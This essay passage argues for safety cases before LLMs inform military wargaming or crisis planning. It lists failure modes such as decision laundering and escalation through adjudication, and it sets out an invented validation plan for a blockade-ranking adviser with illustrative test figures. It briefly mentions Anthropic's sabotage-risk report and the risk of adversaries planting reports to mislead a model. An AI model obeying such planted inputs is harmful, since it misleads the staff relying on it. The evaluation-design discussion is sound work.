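Someone still has to argue that these results justify a particular use. Safety engineers call such an argument a *safety case*, which is structured, backed by evidence and open to checking by others. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the designer draws a boundary around the system, states the conditions in which it will operate, and assesses and reduces the risks. This work continues from development until the system leaves service.

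In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. He is especially concerned about open-ended games, where a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulated world. He lists five failure modes, and other research helps show what they could look like in practice.

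- *Decision laundering* could happen if a staff that already wants a convoy reruns the game until the convoy succeeds, then presents the result as independent analysis. A log of every run would expose this.
- *Adjudication opacity* leaves people unable to see why the umpire ruled as it did. The designers of Snow Globe, the program behind the hawks and doves, regard hallucination as the key to making open-ended games work. That may be true, but it leaves a reviewer with no rulebook to check the rulings against.
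- *Role collapse* occurs when players who should differ act alike, as the pacifists and sociopaths did in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. Snow Globe's hawks and doves did behave differently. However, their descriptions told them whether war was acceptable, which is closer to giving an order than describing a character.
- *Escalation through adjudication* can produce a war that no player chose. Snow Globe's umpire receives the instruction "Include unexpected consequences", which makes the story more realistic but also lets it invent a collision at sea that both sides must answer. Payne's nuclear game had accidents too, but he set their probability and could count them.
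- *Failure of strategic imagination* means that nobody in the game thinks of the move that matters, as with the kamikaze attacks that the Naval War College's games missed.

Failure of strategic imagination is the hardest of these to test, since the tester may lack imagination too. A tester could wait for a real surprise, then give a model trained before it happened a description of the technology available at the time and ask what an enemy might do. If the model suggests what the enemy did, that is evidence of imagination. There might be only a few suitable cases a year. The tester would also have to count the useless suggestions, because a model that proposes a thousand ideas will sometimes be right.

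Matlin concludes that open-ended wargames are useful today for stress-testing models that influence decisions, but that a wargame is not itself a safety case. This seems right, because a game can expose dangerous recommendations, but finding none may only mean that the game missed them.

His demand would be hard to meet in full. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* is a talk about Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. The company called its roughly 60-page document a "risk report" because in other fields the term "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics that AI safety doesn't yet have. War adds another difficulty because, according to Long, safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use rather than from adversaries, which a military adviser will have. An adversary that knows which model a staff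 uses could plant reports designed to mislead the model.

### Human wargames rarely meet this standard either

Someone who wants to use these tools could reply that military officers don't have to provide a safety case for their advice. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for errors and biases, or run enough control games. Human games are expensive, so they are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables.

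The people in charge can also distort a wargame's results. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, warns that senior people lose their specialist knowledge after years of managing organisations instead of running wargames. He also points to conflicts of interest. Career pressure and the belief that one already knows the answer are common in cases of scientific fraud, and both could easily arise when an admiral sponsors a game about their own plan.

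Human wargames aren't rigorous either, so AI tools shouldn't be compared with a rigorous alternative that doesn't exist. But this is a much weaker reason to skip testing the tools. A widely used model could give the same mistaken advice to dozens of headquarters in the same week, whereas a mistaken colonel affects one staff. Models are also far easier to test, because they can face the same crisis 50 times without remembering earlier attempts, as officers would. Replacing people with software also doesn't make a weak game rigorous, a point that an essay in War on the Rocks makes about wargaming technology in general.

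Matlin's demand still goes too far in covering every tool used to "inform planning". That includes a tool that lists awkward questions for officers to consider, which wouldn't justify the effort of a full safety case. DoD's instruction has a better rule, which is to match the effort to the importance and risk of the use. A page of evidence might be enough for the list of questions, while a tool that ranks military options in a crisis needs something close to what Matlin asks for. Human games would benefit from some of the same discipline, such as writing down before play what result would change the sponsor's mind.

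### A validation plan for a blockade adviser

In this invented example, Red's navy has closed the sea routes to an island that Blue has promised to supply. Blue's staff wants an LLM to rank four options: negotiate while the island uses up its stockpiles, fly supplies in, escort a convoy, or attack the blockading ships.

The tool's stated use is to rank these options during the first two weeks of a blockade, before anyone has fired. An officer will give it a briefing of up to ten pages, run it ten times and read all ten rankings. It will not choose targets, umpire wargames or advise the commander directly.

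To verify the tool, testers replace a document in its library and confirm that the new text reaches the model. They also check that the software shuffles the four options, logs every run and always uses the same model version.

In a paired-scenario test, officers write 100 pairs of briefings, and the two briefings in each pair differ in one fact. Five other officers, who don't see the tool's answers, independently name the best option for each briefing. The staff replaces any pair on which fewer than four of them agree. In 80 pairs, the altered fact should change the best option, toward more force in half and toward less in the other half. In the other 20, it shouldn't change the best option.

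The tool ranks the options 50 times for each briefing, 10,000 times in all. It passes a pair if it puts the right option first in at least 40 of the 50 runs on each of its two briefings. On a single briefing, a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 40, compared with 8 per cent for a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time.

The pairs fall into five groups of 20, and the tool must pass at least 18 pairs in a group. A tool that passes 95 per cent of such pairs on average has a 92 per cent chance of reaching 18 in a group, while one that passes 70 per cent has a less than 4 per cent chance. The staff writes down these thresholds before the first run.

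| What changes | Example | Pairs passed (18 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | The island has food for 60 days instead of 10 | 19 |
| Ships and aircraft | Half of Blue's escorts are under repair | 18 |
| Red's orders | Red's ships may not fire first | 18 |
| New weapons | Red has cheap sea drones that can sink cargo ships | 11 |
| Nothing relevant | The port has a different name | 20 |

In eight of the nine failures with new weapons, the tool kept ranking the convoy first. When the testers asked about the weapon afterwards, the tool nearly always described it correctly, so it had not simply missed the sentence about the weapon. This looks like historical anchoring, although the tool might rank convoys first for some other reason. The staff can restrict the tool's use without knowing the cause.

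The scores for the other groups also warrant some caution, because the selection of pairs removed cases where officers disagree about the facts, and real crises contain many of these.

**Escalation.** One hundred officers each judge ten of the original briefings, and half the officers get versions with a 24-hour deadline. The testers run the tool another 5,000 times with the deadline added. The staff has decided that the tool may recommend an attack at most 5 percentage points more often than the officers do, even after allowing for the margin of error.

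Without a deadline, the tool ranks the attack first in 8 per cent of runs, and the officers rank it first in 9 per cent of judgments. The margin of error on the difference is 4 points, so the tool's true rate is unlikely to be more than 3 points above the officers', and the tool passes. With a deadline, the rates are 31 per cent for the tool and 15 per cent for the officers, with a margin of error of 6 points. The tool fails because its true rate is probably at least 10 points above the officers'.

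The accrediting official approves the tool only for briefings that have no deadline and include only weapons on a list of those it handled correctly. In other cases, the officers rank the options themselves. This is a severe restriction, because a crisis serious enough to need advice will often involve both a deadline and something new.

The developer might try to fix the problem by telling the model to name the weapon most likely to defeat each option. The staff would then need 20 new pairs, because the developer has seen the old ones and a prompt adjusted to pass them might not help with any other weapon.

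**Retesting.** The approval ends, and the staff tests again, in any of these cases:

- *The software changes.* A new model version, prompt or document library requires a full rerun, including some pairs that the developer has never seen. League and Dawson suggest storing models locally to avoid updates in the middle of a study. That would also protect an approved tool, but the staff would fall behind the newest models.
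- *Warfare changes.* An intelligence officer keeps a list of the figures that the scenarios assume, such as how often a drone hits a cargo ship. If a new report puts one outside the tested range, the staff stops using the tool for any option that the figure affects. An annual review would be too slow, since the Excalibur shell's hit rate in Ukraine collapsed in about six weeks.
- *The use changes.* Once someone fires, the crisis is outside the stated use, even if the tool's advice still looks sensible.
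- *Six months pass.* A fixed expiry date covers changes in warfare that nobody on the staff has noticed.
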